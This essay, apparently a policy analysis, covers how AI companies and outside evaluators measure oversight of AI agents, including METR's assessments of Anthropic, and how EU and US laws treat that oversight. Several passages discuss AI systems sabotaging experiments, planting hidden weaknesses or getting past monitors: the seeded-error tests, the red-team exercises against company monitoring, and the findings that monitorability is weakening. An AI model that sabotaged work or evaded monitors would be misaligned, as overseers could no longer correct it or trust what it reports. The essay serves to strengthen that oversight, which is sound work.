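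Counts of detected subversion can also rise when attempts fall. Suppose there are 40 attempts one year and the company detects 20% of them, so it records eight. The next year there are only 30 attempts, but better monitoring detects 60%, so it records 18. The company has to know its detection rate to tell whether a change in the count reflects a change in attempts.

Chan and colleagues also propose that a company instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a sealed copy of its working environment, then report the percentage of attempts the company's oversight caught. In this seeded-error test, an AI system supplies the faults, which may be more inventive than a human tester's. The test can't measure how often AI systems would attempt sabotage without being told to, and they may behave differently in an artificial environment.

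### What Anthropic has published

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading companies to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also explained its methods so that other companies could produce comparable figures.

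Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary. Anthropic distinguishes this from work on which AI collaborates with people. When AI leads, it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. The figure is therefore relevant to how much oversight the company needs, but it doesn't measure how good that oversight is.

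For the second area, the share of agents' actions that a monitor reads, or that a person had a chance to stop, measures coverage, not effectiveness. Anthropic's earlier figures on how often a person was involved in the tool calls of customers' agents also measured coverage. To show effectiveness, a company would have to report what share of known bad actions its monitors flagged, and what share somebody then stopped.

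Even coverage can be lower than a company believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's report disclosed an unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face breach. Its later test found that the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in, but Singh notes that OpenAI wasn't running the system during those evaluations. One planted test case a day in each stream of data could have revealed either gap almost at once.

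Outsiders have begun testing AI companies' internal monitoring. METR, an independent evaluator, lists three-week exercises at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October in which testers tried to defeat the monitoring. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. They show that the monitors can fail, but not how often. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own risk staff's, so they can verify its safety practices and track measurements like these.

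### From testing products to looking inside companies

The idea that outsiders should measure AI is older than today's agents. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build permanent teams to track the capabilities and effects of AI systems. They predicted that without such teams, companies would know increasingly more than governments, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement that suited its own interests.

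Whittlestone and Clark modeled their proposal on tests of finished products. In 2018, the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems for analyzing faces worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin color, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year, the US standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information and expected governments to see only what an ordinary customer could.

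A customer can test a face recognition system but can't test how well a company watches the agents that work on its next model, so evaluators now ask for much more access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A company's detection rate from last year may therefore overstate how well its monitors would catch misbehavior by this year's models.

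Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

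Even after eleven weeks of unusual access, METR could only estimate within a wide range how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of ability, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

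The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

That is a serious reason for redaction, since publishing a faster research method could worsen the race that the assessment was meant to help people understand. But the company being assessed also decided what to remove. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies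 share sensitive measurements with auditors or selected officials instead of the public.

Outside access still made a difference. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

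An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation also has reason to be careful about what it writes. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident using more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI. According to Singh, the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation and whether its planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite it to do future investigations had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its main conclusions. It also had too few people to review so much evidence, so it had to rely on AI analysis that it had trouble verifying in the time available.

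### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators have to keep building harder tests as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new, harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

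A test stops being useful when a model can do nearly every task in it, because the evaluator learns only that the model's limit lies somewhere beyond the hardest tasks. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. Later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR placed the model Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

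At the current pace, a set of tasks that could measure horizons of up to 100 hours would stay useful for about seven months. To find out how long each task takes a person, an evaluator has to pay people to do it. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of 100 hours, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years for one person working full time. Many people can work in parallel, but the cost still grows with the length of the tasks.

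New tasks also change the measurement. When METR (2026) replaced its first set of tasks with the expanded one, its estimate of how quickly time horizons have doubled since 2024 went from every 109 days to every 89. Time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second.

The latest tests include work that a computer can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tests are harder for models to outgrow, but they again need human judges, who are slow and may disagree with each other.

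Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no".

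The same will happen to seeded-error tests. If a company keeps planting last year's faults, an AI reviewer may learn to catch all of them while missing the new kinds that this year's agents produce.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

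Neither duty applies yet. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone both duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as elevators.

Three U.S. states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers, all summarized in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits.

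| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Does it require a test of whether oversight catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Assign competent overseers and keep logs | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
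| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit each year | Depends on what the auditors test |

California's law requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The developer must describe how it manages this risk but doesn't have to show that its monitors would catch such a model. Incident reports have a similar gap, because a company can report only the incidents it notices. An Illinois auditor could plant faults and publish the share that went undetected, or could only confirm that the company followed its own procedures.

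Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticized this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that most assume abilities people don't have. In the experiments he reviewed, people struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and often made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. He concluded that such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the person overseeing it.

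There is still a good case for legal duties. A company that bears little of the harm from its mistakes has little reason to pay for checking. A duty gives overseers grounds to demand time, training and the authority to stop a system. It also gives people who are refused a loan or a job someone to appeal to. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who handle individual cases, such as judges with a risk score in front of them. It doesn't show that people are equally bad at setting limits, running audits or stopping a system that has clearly failed.

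How an oversight duty is designed matters more than whether one exists. Anthropic has argued against requiring people to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in jc-aiwiki). It would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its point.

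Green proposes a stricter remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that experiments support its proposed form of human oversight. The public could then review the agency's case. For AI agents, this would mean publishing the results of seeded-error tests, with their uncertainty, before allowing the agents to do more. An outside tester would have to choose the errors, since a company could choose easy ones. The EU could move in this direction without a new law if regulators interpreted "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence of how many errors the overseers catch.
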